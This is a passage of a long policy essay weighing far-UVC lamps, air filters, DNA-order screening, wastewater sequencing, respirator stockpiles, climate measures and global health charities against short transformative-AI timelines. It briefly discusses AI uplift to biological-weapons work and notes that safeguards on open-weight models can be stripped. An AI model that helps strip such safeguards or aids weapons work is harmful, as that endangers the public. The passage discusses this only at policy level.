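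Better evidence is coming slowly. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* describes a trial of 848 units in 12 French nursing homes, which was due to finish its second winter in April 2026. Some units contain a hidden filter that blocks the ultraviolet light, so neither staff nor residents know which ones work. In Canada, Research Nova Scotia (2023) gave another $1.1 million to a care-home study of far-UVC. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* (Nix, Meeker and colleagues, 2024) sets out the plan for a randomised trial. In June 2026, Kristensen's team knew of only one randomised trial of far-UVC in care homes, and it was still running.

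### Skin, eyes and ozone

The safety of far-UVC depends on the lamp as well as the wavelength. Miller, Eadie and colleagues report in *Far-UVC* that a 2015 study found reddened skin and DNA damage under far-UVC lamps. Later studies found no immediate skin effects when an optical filter removed the longer wavelengths that the lamps also emit. But nobody has settled exactly how much of that light a filter must remove, and lamps vary, so a buyer needs measurements for the particular model.

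Countries also disagree about the safe dose. The international guideline, which the Danish trial followed, allows about 23 millijoules per square centimetre a day at 222 nanometres. In 2022, an American body that advises on workplace hazards raised its limits to about 160 for eyes and 480 for skin. Because a lamp cleans roughly in proportion to its light, the American limit for eyes allows about seven times as much cleaning as the international guideline. Kaufman's example uses the American limits, so a country that follows the international guideline might have to dim the lamp or run it for fewer hours.

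Kristensen and colleagues consider far-UVC safe for skin and eyes within these limits, but hardly anyone has lived or worked under the lamps for decades.

Far-UVC also turns some of the oxygen in the air into ozone, which irritates the lungs and reacts with cleaning products and skin oils to form other pollutants. Ventilation removes the ozone, so it builds up most in poorly ventilated rooms, which are also the ones that most need cleaner air. In early measurements in the Danish homes, ozone levels were too low for the instrument to detect. The team then expanded its monitoring, because most existing studies were of small, empty rooms. Mechanical filters produce no ozone, and they remove dust and smoke as well as germs.

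### From a few rooms to nearly all of them

Anyone can buy a far-UVC lamp today, and no regulator has to approve it. Blueprint Biosecurity, a non-profit that promotes the technology, argues in the Works in Progress article that this is part of the problem, because no regulator can reassure the public about the lamps and no manufacturer wants to pay for trials that would help its competitors just as much. Blueprint's plan, published in March 2025, starts with measuring the doses that real rooms need and checking the biological and chemical effects, followed by large randomised trials. Pandora Report's *Lighting The Way* (2025) identifies missing exposure guidelines and product standards as obstacles to wider use.

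Funding has started to arrive. UNMC's *Josh Santarpia, PhD, announced as EXHALE award recipient* (2025) describes grants of about $1 million from Blueprint to test far-UVC in real use. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, describes a five-year Blueprint research programme with a trial in about 50 places. SEJ's *Buildings May Soon Have ‘Immune Systems’ That Fight Airborne Disease* (2026) reports that the US government is spending $150 million on technology for clean indoor air.

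Official advice exists but has little force. CDC's *Improving Air Cleanliness* (2024) recommends filtration and germicidal ultraviolet light. ASHRAE, an American society of building engineers, published a standard for controlling airborne infection in 2023. Its classroom target is about 68 cubic metres of clean air an hour per person when the risk of infection is high. A class of 30 would therefore need about 2,000 cubic metres an hour. Supplying all of that would take 13 portable filters at the setting used in the English trial, or fewer if ventilation supplied some of it. The standard is voluntary unless a building code adopts it. American model codes change every three years, states and cities take longer to adopt them, and most of the codes' rules apply only to new buildings and major renovations.

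The equipment is fairly cheap. By Kaufman's figures, the $500 lamp costs about $17 per square metre over five years in the 30-square-metre room, including electricity. In a 240-square-metre hall, where the light travels further before it hits a wall, three lamps would cost about $6 per square metre and supply nearly six air changes an hour. The best-value commercial filter costs about $9 per square metre for five air changes an hour at full speed, in a room of any size. At that speed, the noise makes it hard to hold a conversation beside the filter, and running it at half speed doubles the cost. These figures exclude an electrician's time.

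Upgrading all buildings in the United States would still be expensive. *Are far-UVC interventions overhyped?* cites an estimate of $120–420 billion, or roughly $350 to $1,200 per American. The country's commercial buildings have about 9 billion square metres of floor space. Even with one lamp for every 80 square metres, these buildings would need more than 110 million lamps, plus about 22 million replacements a year. The $500 lamp and a $2,500 rival both contain the same company's light source, so the industry would first need many more factories. Price is a bigger obstacle in poorer countries. One reader of Kaufman's post calculated that the $500 lamp costs more than nine months' minimum wage in Nigeria. Kaufman would recommend filters there instead, because they also remove dust.

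A cheap safety device can spread quickly, as smoke alarms did in the United States. Fewer than 10 per cent of American homes had one in 1975, about half did by the early 1980s, and more than 90 per cent did by the mid-1990s. Alarms cost little, householders could fit them with a screwdriver, and many states required them. But a survey in the early 1990s found that about a fifth of homes with alarms had none that worked. Automatic sprinklers, which need pipes and a plumber, have spread much more slowly. Inventors patented them in the 1870s, but only about 5 per cent of occupied American homes had them by 2011.

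Installing plug-in filters is more like installing smoke alarms, while installing wired lamps and new ducts is more like installing sprinklers. The research also has to be done before public bodies can require any of them. The English trial took almost five years from enrolling its first home to publishing its results, and the Australian trial took nearly four. If governments wrote standards while trials were still running and installation then went as fast as it did for smoke alarms, 90 per cent of the rooms where people gather could have clean air in about 20 years, though that is optimistic for anything that needs wiring.

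The next table compares such a programme with one that equips fewer rooms within two years. In the longer programme, installation rises steadily from year 3 to year 20. In both programmes, owners replace equipment when it wears out, and the cut-off assumption applies.

| | Median 12 years | Median 5 years | Median 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that coverage in year 20 is in time | 31% | 6% | 0.1% |
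| Break-even multiplier between year 2 and year 20, constant hazard | 2.8 | 12 | 512 |
| Break-even multiplier, long tail | 2.3 | 3.6 | 5.5 |
| Expected years of use per room, two-year programme | 16 | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| Expected years of use per room, 20-year programme | 9.3 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The multipliers in the second and third rows apply to benefits that arrive only when coverage is complete, such as stopping an epidemic. If each room brings benefits as soon as it is equipped, the long programme does better, as does the city's gradual refit. With a five-year median, a room in the long programme then gives about a third as much expected use as a room in the two-year programme, rather than a twelfth.

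### What partial coverage buys

A nurse in a ward with clean air is safer whether or not the school across the road has it. This direct protection grows roughly in proportion to the number of people and hours the equipment covers.

Air cleaning protects everyone else in a different pattern, because each infection prevented also prevents the infections it would have caused. Suppose each person infected with a new virus passes it to three others, and each round of infections takes five days. If air cleaning prevents two-thirds of transmission, each case causes only one more and the epidemic stops growing. The table shows what smaller reductions would achieve if nobody took any other measures.

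| Cut in transmission | Time to grow from 100 to 100,000 new infections per round | Share of people eventually infected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 days | 94% |
| 20% | 39 days | 88% |
| 40% | 59 days | 73% |
| 60% | 189 days | 31% |
| 68% | Never | Almost none |

The first 20 per cent cut spares only 6 per cent of the population, while increasing the cut from 40 to 60 per cent spares 42 per cent, which favours completing the programme. But a 40 per cent cut gives a government almost an extra month to distribute masks, and a 60 per cent cut gives it five months, perhaps enough to start vaccinating.

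The cut in transmission equals the share of infections that would otherwise happen in equipped rooms, multiplied by the fraction of those that the equipment prevents. If half of all infections would happen in equipped rooms and the lamps prevent 80 per cent of those, total infections fall by 40 per cent. Infections at home limit how much equipping offices, shops and schools can reduce the total.

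In school experiments that began in the 1930s, William Wells put ultraviolet lamps in classrooms near Philadelphia. During a 1941 measles epidemic, far fewer of the vulnerable children in those classrooms caught the disease than in rooms without lamps. Later trials in New York State and England found much smaller benefits or none. Researchers suspected that children were infecting one another on buses and at home, where there were no lamps.

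Even near-universal coverage would not be enough to stop the most contagious diseases. *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks* estimated that mass deployment of ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light would cut the spread of a measles-like germ by 68 per cent. If each case would otherwise infect 15 people, it would still infect nearly five. The report, which has since been revised, put the contribution at about a third of the effort needed to prevent such a pandemic. A 68 per cent cut would stop the milder virus in the table above, but achieving it would require lamps and filters to work far better across whole countries than they have so far in care homes.

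### Hospitals, stores of lamps and home-made filters

Equipping hospitals and essential workplaces avoids most of these delays. Inpatient hospitals occupy only two or three per cent of American commercial floor space, so at one lamp per 80 square metres they would need around 3 million lamps, compared with 110 million for all commercial space. Hospitals also have their own engineers, and keeping a hospital open helps even people who never enter it. Hay's team estimated that 15 filters would cost £10,275 per care home over five years, or £154 million for all care homes in England, but this would have paid for only the low rate of air cleaning that failed in their trial.

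Even hospitals are still at an early stage with germicidal ultraviolet light. In October 2026, CHAIR (2026), a Canadian coalition against infections caught in hospitals and the community, announced plans to test upper-room ultraviolet units in Winnipeg and British Columbia. It had signed letters of intent with the health authorities there, and the pilots will measure whether the units reduce respiratory illness as well as germs in the air. A hospital with a two-year deadline would have to buy units before most such results arrive.

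The quickest upgrade may be to fit MERV-13 filters in existing central ventilation systems. California Air Resources Board (2025) funded a trial of portable filters in 435 Los Angeles classrooms, and all 17 schools involved already had MERV-13 filters in their central systems because of COVID-19. Schools with suitable ducts can fit them at their next filter change, as long as they also run the fan when nobody needs heating or cooling.

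Governments could also stockpile lamps for an emergency. Stored lamps don't wear out, and officials could accept more uncertainty about their long-term safety during a deadly outbreak. Installation would still be slow if it needed electricians, so the stockpile should include plugs and stands, like the wheeled stands the Danish trial used in 72 bedrooms. A reader of *Are far-UVC interventions overhyped?* suggested moving existing lamps to the most critical workplaces in an extreme pandemic, which would make lamps in ordinary offices part of the reserve. Lamps in a warehouse don't prevent colds in the meantime, and they help in an outbreak only if someone recognises it early enough to install them.

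An amateur can build a *Corsi–Rosenthal box*, a household fan taped to a cube of MERV-13 filters, in under an hour. Kaufman estimates that over five years in the small room, each air change per hour costs $95 with this box, $79 with a single filter taped to a fan, and $53 with the best-value commercial unit. Shops could sell out of filters within days of an outbreak, so a city might store filters and rely on residents to own fans. In countries where box fans and furnace filters are hard to find, a commercial unit would probably be cheaper.

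Noise affects all of these filters. Staff in the English trial told researchers that one resident kept switching off the nearest unit because he disliked wasting electricity. Kaufman recently found a filter unplugged in a public place, and the Danish team found a few of its silent lamps unplugged too. In a pandemic, people would have a stronger reason to leave the machines on.

### Benefits that start with the first room

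The best argument for continuing is that the equipment provides benefits soon after it is installed, even though full coverage is slow. A lamp that lasts five years gives an expected 4.3 years of use before transformative AI if the median arrival time is 12 years away, 3.6 if it is five years away and 2.4 if it is two years away. A short timeline therefore removes much less of the value of a lamp installed today than of a national building code that takes effect in 2040.

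If the lamps work in practice, the savings from preventing ordinary illness could cover their cost. The $500 lamp costs about $100 a year, so if a day of sick leave costs an employer $250, the lamp pays for itself by preventing less than half a day's absence a year across everyone in the room. In *Cost-benefit analysis of far-UVC lamps for reducing indoor infection transmission*, Matysik, Christian and colleagues (2026) used a computer model of Switzerland and Germany and judged the lamps highly cost-effective in normal winters as well as pandemics, though they want tests in real buildings. Shoubridge's team calculated that a 9 per cent reduction would prevent 92 infections a year per 1,000 care-home residents.

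Clean air also protects people before anyone knows there is a threat. A mask stockpile helps hospital staff only after someone has detected the threat, while a filter that already runs all day would catch a new virus the first time it entered the building. This matters most for a virus that spreads widely before its victims feel ill, and an attacker might choose such a virus for that reason.

A short timeline threatens the parts of the programme that bring benefits only later: building codes, new factories and five-year trials. With a two-year median, such a trial is as unlikely to finish in time as a new PhD. It could still be good value, because a few million dollars of research might stop a government from wasting billions on equipment that doesn't work. A funder with a two-year median could ask for a faster trial that puts strong, quiet air cleaning in every room of a few dozen buildings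 for one winter and measures both the air and the infections.

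## Pandemic early warning, stockpiles and rapid response

Even if governments can't clean the air in every building soon, they can make dangerous germs harder to create and prepare to detect and contain an outbreak. The forum commenter favoured both, partly because AI might make engineered pandemics more likely. Tests of that idea in 2025 and 2026 gave mixed results.

### What AI has changed

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026), novices had up to 13 hours to work on computer-based biology problems. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The models often did even better on their own, so the novices weren't making full use of them.

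The results for laboratory work were very different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the Active Site trial, in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting basic laboratory procedures. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 5.2 per cent of those with AI (four people) completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it (five people). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from AI, but the AI group's success rate was still far below the 27 per cent that the median forecaster had expected.

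The trial used AI models from mid-2025. Forecasters who had seen the results expected the AI group's success rate to reach only 7 per cent if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030, but forecasters have underestimated AI's progress in virology once before.

Official assessments are similarly divided. In October 2026 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* also reports that the UK AI Security Institute found models getting better at biology questions but still struggling to complete a whole design task. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an international group of experts who think AI is already lowering the expertise needed for misuse. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade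 and colleagues, 2026) attributes the threat to cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation as well as AI.

Experts also disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or makes trained people more efficient, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The publicly known cases involve trained people. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which researchers had used Claude for work that could have aided weapons development, and it banned accounts in response, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. If AI mainly helps trained people, fewer people could attempt an attack, but each would be more likely to succeed.

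Altogether, this evidence supports some increase in risk but doesn't show how large. It doesn't support the fivefold rise that experts predicted before the laboratory trial.

### Model safeguards and DNA orders

A developer can build safeguards into a model from the day it goes on sale. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with measures to stop it from helping with certain weapons-related tasks. The company called them a precaution prompted by the model's improving test results.

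Protecting one model does little if an attacker can use another. People can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, whose developers publish the files for anyone to run, and the *International AI Safety Report* adds that many safeguards have had little thorough testing. The most hopeful forecast about safeguards comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose experts expected safeguards and DNA screening together to remove most of the risk that AI added. But they were asked to assume that governments also required the most advanced models to be closed, and no such requirement is in force.

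Screening DNA orders would work whichever AI model an attacker used. Laboratories buy made-to-order DNA from specialist companies, which can check each customer and compare each order with the genes of dangerous germs and toxins. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) favoured using screening and model safeguards together, so that one can catch what the other misses.

The United States has just tightened its rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Donald Trump ordered a new policy in May 2025, and the White House issued it on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. It takes full effect in October 2027. Anyone with federal money for life-sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, who must use screening software that a government agency has tested. Laboratory machines that print DNA must be set up to block any job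 that the software hasn't approved. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the policy exempts privately funded buyers. A later president could also change the policy. NTI wants Congress to pass a law covering every supplier early in its next term, which begins in January 2027. Two senators proposed such a law in the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, and a similar bill is before the House. NTI's proposal would then give the Commerce Department a year to write the rules, so they are unlikely to be in place before 2028. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects foreign suppliers to adopt American standards to keep their American customers.

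*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a target for 2030 that more than 80 per cent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If suppliers meet the target at the end of that year, the chance that they do so before transformative AI arrives is 57 per cent with a five-year median for its arrival, and 25 per cent with a two-year median. Screening can be introduced faster than a new treaty or building code, but it still takes years.

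### Looking for every germ at once

An ordinary test detects one germ, chosen in advance. *Metagenomic sequencing* reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can find a virus that nobody was looking for. Because infected people shed viruses into the sewers, one sewage sample can cover a whole town. Technicians extract the genetic material and read millions or billions of short fragments. Software then compares the fragments with known organisms and picks out those that look engineered, resemble a known threat or become more common from week to week.

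The main difficulty is that very few of the fragments come from any one human virus. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated how few by comparing sewage data with infection rates for 11 viruses. According to SecureBio's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe*, they expressed the result as the fraction of fragments that come from a virus when 1 per cent of people are infected.

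Suppose that fraction is one in 10 million. A sample of a billion fragments would contain about 100 from the virus when 1 per cent of people are infected, and about ten when one person in 1,000 is. If ten fragments are enough for detection, the system would detect the virus when one person in 1,000 is infected. At an assumed $1,000 per billion fragments, weekly samples from 100 sites would cost $5.2 million a year for sequencing alone. Detection at one in 10,000 would need ten times as many fragments and cost $52 million a year. If infections triple every five days, the extra $47 million a year would allow detection about ten and a half days earlier. The true fraction, and therefore the cost, varies enormously between viruses, sewers and laboratory methods.

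Nasal swabs contain much more of a respiratory virus than sewage does, but each comes from only one person. If one person in 1,000 is infected, 1,000 random swabs have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one infected person. If one in 100 is infected, 100 swabs give the same chance. Hospitals can also sequence samples from intensive-care patients, though these patients usually arrive a week or more after infection. *A multi-scale model to evaluate airport wastewater surveillance and ICU genomic monitoring* (Reddy, Tsui and colleagues, 2026) examines that approach alongside the testing of airport sewage, which could reveal a virus arriving from abroad.

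*Comparing sampling strategies for early detection* considers a virus that spreads before anyone notices symptoms. It suggests that stopping the spread at that point is unlikely, but argues that detection would still bring major benefits after one person in 1,000, or even one in 100, has been infected. In the United States, that would be about 340,000 or 3.4 million people.

Doctors might notice a virus that quickly makes people very ill almost as soon as environmental sampling would detect it. In *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens*, Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues (2026) compared environmental sampling with wearable sensors and monitoring of patients' symptoms. Environmental sampling was fastest in their model, followed by wearables, but both lost their advantage when the disease spread very easily or caused obvious symptoms.

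Coverage is still thin. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) presents 1,206 samples that the CASPER network collected from 27 American sites in two years. That would be one sample per site every 16 days if every site had taken part throughout, although sites that joined late must have sampled more often. A virus that triples every five days grows almost fivefold between weekly samples and 34-fold in 16 days. For such a virus, sampling more often could lead to earlier detection by as much as sequencing more deeply. AI may also speed up the analysis. Grimm suggests in *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* that AI agents could examine suspicious fragments that specialists now have to check.

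### Respirators for the people who must go to work

The United States has about 50 million essential workers, in fields such as health care, food and electricity. In 2022 its national stockpile held about 540 million disposable N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that filter out at least 95 per cent of airborne particles. If each worker used one a day, the stockpile would have lasted less than 11 days.

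A reusable respirator has a rubber-like facepiece and replaceable filters, and one can last a worker through a pandemic. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* gives a price of $20 to $40 and a shelf life of about ten years for the facepiece and five for the filters. Equipping all 50 million workers would cost $1–2 billion. The respirators would take up about 1.5 per cent of the storage space of an equivalent supply of N95s.

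Health workers alone need far fewer respirators. The National Academies' *Reusable Elastomeric Respirators in Health Care* (2019) describes a model in which a severe pandemic would require more than 6 million disposable respirators per million inhabitants, or slightly more than 10,000 reusable ones. For the United States, that means about 2 billion disposables, or 3.4 million reusables costing roughly $70–140 million. The Center for Health Security's *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators* (2024) proposed starting with 200,000 reusables for about $10 million, enough for one in 250 essential workers.

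Waiting for an outbreak before buying supplies is risky because everyone else will be buying them too. After Ebola killed a patient in the United States in 2014, orders for protective equipment rose 10- to 200-fold, according to the CDC. Factories may also lose workers to illness when demand is highest.

Persuading a government to stockpile respirators can take longer than making them. BlueDot's *Respirator Stockpile Advocacy* estimates that it would take a campaign of two to three years to get one government to commit to a large stockpile. Preparation also involves more than buying respirators. American employers must normally arrange medical evaluations and other checks before workers use them, so the Federation of American Scientists wants regulators to announce in advance when they would relax these rules. A few workers could not wear this type of respirator.

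Stockpiles also expire. The United States once owned about 20 million doses of a newer smallpox vaccine that also protects against mpox, a related disease. When mpox spread around the world in 2022, the US stockpile held only about 2,400 usable doses. Respirators may keep better. The government does not require manufacturers to set a shelf life for this kind of respirator, and the filter doesn't necessarily stop working on the date printed on the box. But somebody has to test old stock, and *Tips for Managing Personal Protective Equipment in Your Stockpile* (Moore, Greenawald and Cichowicz) notes the high cost of replacing it. Many American states have thrown away equipment they bought in 2020.

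### From the first genome to a vaccine

Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 on 11 January 2020. Researchers in Berlin had a test ready within days. But the CDC's test had a faulty component, and most American laboratories couldn't use their own tests until regulators changed the rules on 29 February.

Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in two days and gave it to the first volunteer in March 2020. On 2 December, Britain became the first country to approve a fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech. Trials and manufacturing took up nearly all of the 11 months before approval, so an AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved very little time. Half of Americans had received at least one dose by the end of May 2021, but only about one in ten people in low-income countries had by the end of that year.

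Existing drugs helped covid-19 patients sooner than new ones did. By June 2020 a British trial had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved the lives of some severely ill patients. Paxlovid, a new antiviral pill, was not authorised in America until December 2021.

Factories increased mask production even faster. China's output rose about twelvefold during February 2020, to around 116 million a day, but fewer than 2 million of those were N95s.

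Two outbreaks in Uganda show how much time preparation can save. In September 2022, the country declared an outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola that had no approved vaccine. Experimental doses arrived 79 days later, when the outbreak was almost over. The virus returned in January 2025, and a vaccine trial began four days after the declaration because researchers already had doses and a trial plan, which they could not have had for an unknown virus.

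In 2021 the G7 governments endorsed a goal of having vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. If each infected person passed the virus to three others every five days, and nobody acted to slow it, the epidemic would peak about two months after reaching 100 new infections per five-day period. Even a vaccine ready in 100 days would probably come too late for most people unless respirators, distancing or cleaner air slowed the spread.

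| Measure | Time to set up | Time to useful coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on an AI model | Ready at release | Unknown: other capable models need them too |
| American DNA screening | 18 months from order to policy | 29 months for federally funded buyers; 2030 target for most suppliers |
| Wastewater sequencing | Probably months for one site | 27 American sites in two years of CASPER data |
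| Reusable respirators | Two to three years to win a large commitment | Depends on factories; health workers could come first |
| COVID-19 vaccine | 11 months to first approval | 16½ months until half of Americans had one dose |

### Eighteen months against ten years

Suppose the US government has already approved the money for respirators. Contracts take six months, and factories then deliver a million respirators a month. After 18 months, 12 million workers in hospitals, power stations and similar places have one, at a total cost of $600 million, or $50 each. The alternative is to clean the air in most American buildings over ten years for $120 billion, the low end of the estimate for upgrading them all. Ten years is optimistic, and a programme of that size would more plausibly take 20.

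In this example, there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a pandemic that would infect everyone without protection. Half of the workers' infections would happen at work, and respirators prevent 90 per cent of those, or 45 per cent of the total. Clean air prevents 30 per cent of infections among 300 million people. The table shows the expected number of infections prevented before transformative AI arrives, if the hazard rate is constant and both kinds of equipment are kept in working order.

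| | Median 12 years | Median 5 years | Median 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respirators, ready after 18 months | 860,000 | 320,000 | 93,000 |
| Clean air, if it helps only when complete | 8.7 million | 1.6 million | 81,000 |
| Clean air, if each room helps at once | 11.8 million | 3.5 million | 730,000 |
| Infections prevented per dollar: respirators compared with room-by-room clean air | 14 times as many | 18 times as many | 26 times as many |

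The air programme prevents more infections in nearly every case because it reaches 25 times as many people. The respirators prevent more per dollar even with a 12-year median AI timeline, and shortening the median to two years doesn't quite double their advantage. Their low cost therefore matters much more than their speed. A government should buy the respirators first whatever it believes about AI, but once essential workers have them, further spending will prevent fewer infections per dollar.

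These figures leave out benefits of both measures. Clean air also prevents colds and flu every year, and workers protected by respirators can keep water and electricity running for everyone else. If a charity first had to campaign for the respirators for two and a half years, they would be ready in four years instead of 18 months. Their chance of being in time would fall from 81 to 57 per cent with a five-year median timeline, and from 59 to 25 per cent with a two-year median.

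### Warning, response and upkeep

An alarm is useful only if people can act on it. Suppose a government needs two weeks to hand out stored respirators, and infections triple every five days. If the alarm comes when one person in 1,000 has been infected, about 2 per cent of workers will have caught the virus before they get a respirator, compared with about 20 per cent if it comes when one in 100 has been infected. If the government has no stockpile and factories need three months to make the respirators, the epidemic will have passed its peak before they arrive, even with the earlier alarm.

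Officials must also be willing to act on a few fragments of unfamiliar genetic material. They could agree beforehand on which findings would trigger a second test and which would release the stockpiles. Reaching that agreement costs little and could take months rather than years, but without it a government might spend the ten days it gained deciding what to do.

The quick measures need continuing money. A sequencing network stops producing warnings when it can't pay its staff, whereas a lamp or filter keeps cleaning the air after the programme that bought it has ended, until it wears out or somebody switches it off. If the median time to transformative AI is five years, a network that starts now and always keeps its funding will run for an expected 7.2 years before transformative AI arrives. A 15 per cent chance each year of losing its funding for good reduces this to 3.3 years, slightly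 less than the 3.6 years of use expected from a lamp that lasts five.

Failing to maintain a stockpile does less harm if AI timelines are short. If nobody replaces the respirators' filters after five years, the respirators become unusable. The stockpile then loses 75 per cent of its expected years of protection if the median time to transformative AI is 12 years, half if it is five years, and 18 per cent if it is two years. A planner who expects transformative AI around 2029 can reasonably buy one set of filters and leave the next purchase for later.

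A respirator stockpile is less vulnerable to budget cuts if the respirators are kept at workplaces. The Federation of American Scientists wants employers to keep one at work for each critical employee, at a cost of about $3 per person per year. Workers could use them during flu outbreaks or wildfires, which would also show who had trouble wearing one. If the government later cut funding, employers such as hospitals and power stations would still have the facepieces and would only need to buy new filters.

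## Climate, global health and farmed animals

A project's benefits can arrive long after the project finishes. A country can close a coal power station within a few years, but most of the harm this prevents would have happened decades later. Short AI timelines therefore raise the same choice between fast and slow work on climate policy, disease, poverty and farmed animals.

### Carbon dioxide, methane and adaptation

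Carbon dioxide takes time to warm the planet because the upper ocean heats up more slowly than the air. In *Maximum warming occurs about one decade after carbon dioxide emission*, Ricke and Caldeira (2014) combined carbon-cycle and climate models and found a median of 10.1 years between an emission and its peak warming, with a 90 per cent range of 6.6 to 30.7 years. Most of the warming then lasts for more than a century, according to the study's publisher, IOP Publishing.

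The economic damage builds up even more slowly, since a very hot year can lower a country's output long afterwards. Stanford University's *Past greenhouse gas emissions will cost global economy trillions* (2026) describes a study by Marshall Burke and colleagues, who calculate that a tonne of carbon dioxide takes 25 years to do half of its expected damage. They estimate that one extra long-haul flight a year did about $165 of damage worldwide up to 2020, and that the same emissions will do about $25,000 more by 2100.

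Methane acts sooner than carbon dioxide: it is around 80 times as powerful over 20 years but stays in the atmosphere for only about a decade (Logan, 2026, *The Secretary-General's call to action on methane*). Under the cut-off assumption, only harm that occurs before transformative AI arrives counts. The next table shows how much of the harm from one tonne of each gas would fall in that period if the hazard rate is constant.

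| Share of harm before transformative AI | Median 12 years | Median 5 years | Median 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 30% | 14% | 6% |
| Methane | 63% | 42% | 22% |

For carbon dioxide, the table spreads half of the damage evenly over the first 25 years and the rest over the next 50. For methane, it treats the harm as proportional to the gas still in the air. Neither assumption accounts for the ocean delaying warming, so the true shares are probably lower.

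Some methane cuts are also quick to make. Logan reports that oil and gas companies could avoid about three-quarters of their methane emissions with existing technology, often cheaply. By February 2026, a United Nations satellite system had sent more than 5,000 alerts about major methane releases in 33 countries, but governments and companies responded to only 12 per cent of alerts in 2025. Methane from rubbish takes longer to cut because buried food can give off the gas for decades. If every country in the Global Methane Pledge kept it, they would avoid only 0.1 to 0.2°C of warming by 2050.

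These delays explain the forum commenter's advice to put adaptation ahead of emissions cuts. The world emits roughly 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which adds a little under 0.02°C of warming. Even if every country halved its emissions tomorrow, the weather in 2032 would be almost the same. Someone who wants to save lives before then has to help people cope with heatwaves, floods and failed harvests.

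The commenter's two examples, extreme weather on several continents at once and the collapse of the subpolar gyre, could cause sudden food shortages. Governments could prepare for these shortages with many of the measures that would help after a nuclear war, such as emergency rules for sharing grain.

Some adaptation is slow, though. A heatwave killed about 15,000 people in France in August 2003, and the government had a national heat plan by the next summer. But London didn't have a working Thames Barrier until 1982, 29 years after the North Sea flood of 1953. If the median time to transformative AI is five years, a project as slow as the barrier would have about a 2 per cent chance of being finished before transformative AI arrived.

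Emissions cuts are worth much more if the damage continues to matter after the transition. If harm after transformative AI counts half as much as harm before it, then with a five-year median timeline, preventing a tonne of carbon dioxide keeps 57 per cent of its value, compared with 14 per cent if later harm counts for nothing. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere even if the economy changes. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) also warns that AI's own demand for energy may speed up climate change.

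How much the later damage matters depends largely on whether AI makes it cheap to remove carbon dioxide from the air. If a tonne emitted today were removed in ten years, preventing that emission would save only ten years of damage and the cost of removal. If removal stayed expensive, the tonne would keep warming the planet into the next century. A far richer world could protect people better from the heat, but only if it chose to spend the money on those who need it.

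### Nets, deworming and schooling

Some global health charities produce most of their benefits quickly, while others take much longer. An insecticide-treated mosquito net lasts about three years, so nearly all the malaria it prevents would occur within a few years. Deworming tablets are just as quick to hand out, but GiveWell's case for them depends largely on higher earnings when treated children grow up. The benefits of schooling are similarly delayed.

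The table below shows how much of each programme's value remains under the cut-off assumption. It assumes that families hang the nets a year after the donation. For deworming, it uses GiveWell's model, in which extra income starts after eight years and lasts for 40. For schooling, it assumes that an eight-year-old starts work at 18 and earns more for 40 years. The two income rows also apply GiveWell's 4 per cent discount rate, both with and without AI.

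| Share of value that remains | Median 12 years | Median 5 years | Median 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosquito nets | 87% | 71% | 44% |
| Deworming | 32% | 9% | 0.8% |
| Schooling | 28% | 7% | 0.4% |

GiveWell's 4 per cent discount rate already includes a small allowance for upheaval. According to *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, 1.7 percentage points are for incomes that would rise anyway, 0.9 for non-monetary benefits that compound over time, and 1.4 for unforeseen events such as a catastrophe or a major change in economic structure. By the essay's 2022 calculations, a 5 per cent rate would make deworming 19 per cent less cost-effective, and a 7 per cent rate would make it about 45 per cent less cost-effective. The higher rate came from a forecast that gave transformative AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, a date many forecasters would now consider late.

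The contrast between nets and deworming is slightly weaker than it appears in the table, because GiveWell also credits nets with raising children's later income. If later income made up a third of a net's estimated value, a five-year median would cut the total value to about half.

One reader of the essay argued that saving a life shouldn't lose value in this way. A child saved by a net in 2028 may still be alive after the transition, and that life could be longer and better than anyone now expects. On this view, a funder should discount the child's later years only for the chance of extinction or another global catastrophe. Extra income does lose value, because it matters less to someone AI has already made rich. Oscar Delaney, who wrote the essay, thought these were good points. They make the case for nets stronger than the table suggests, but they don't strengthen the case for deworming.

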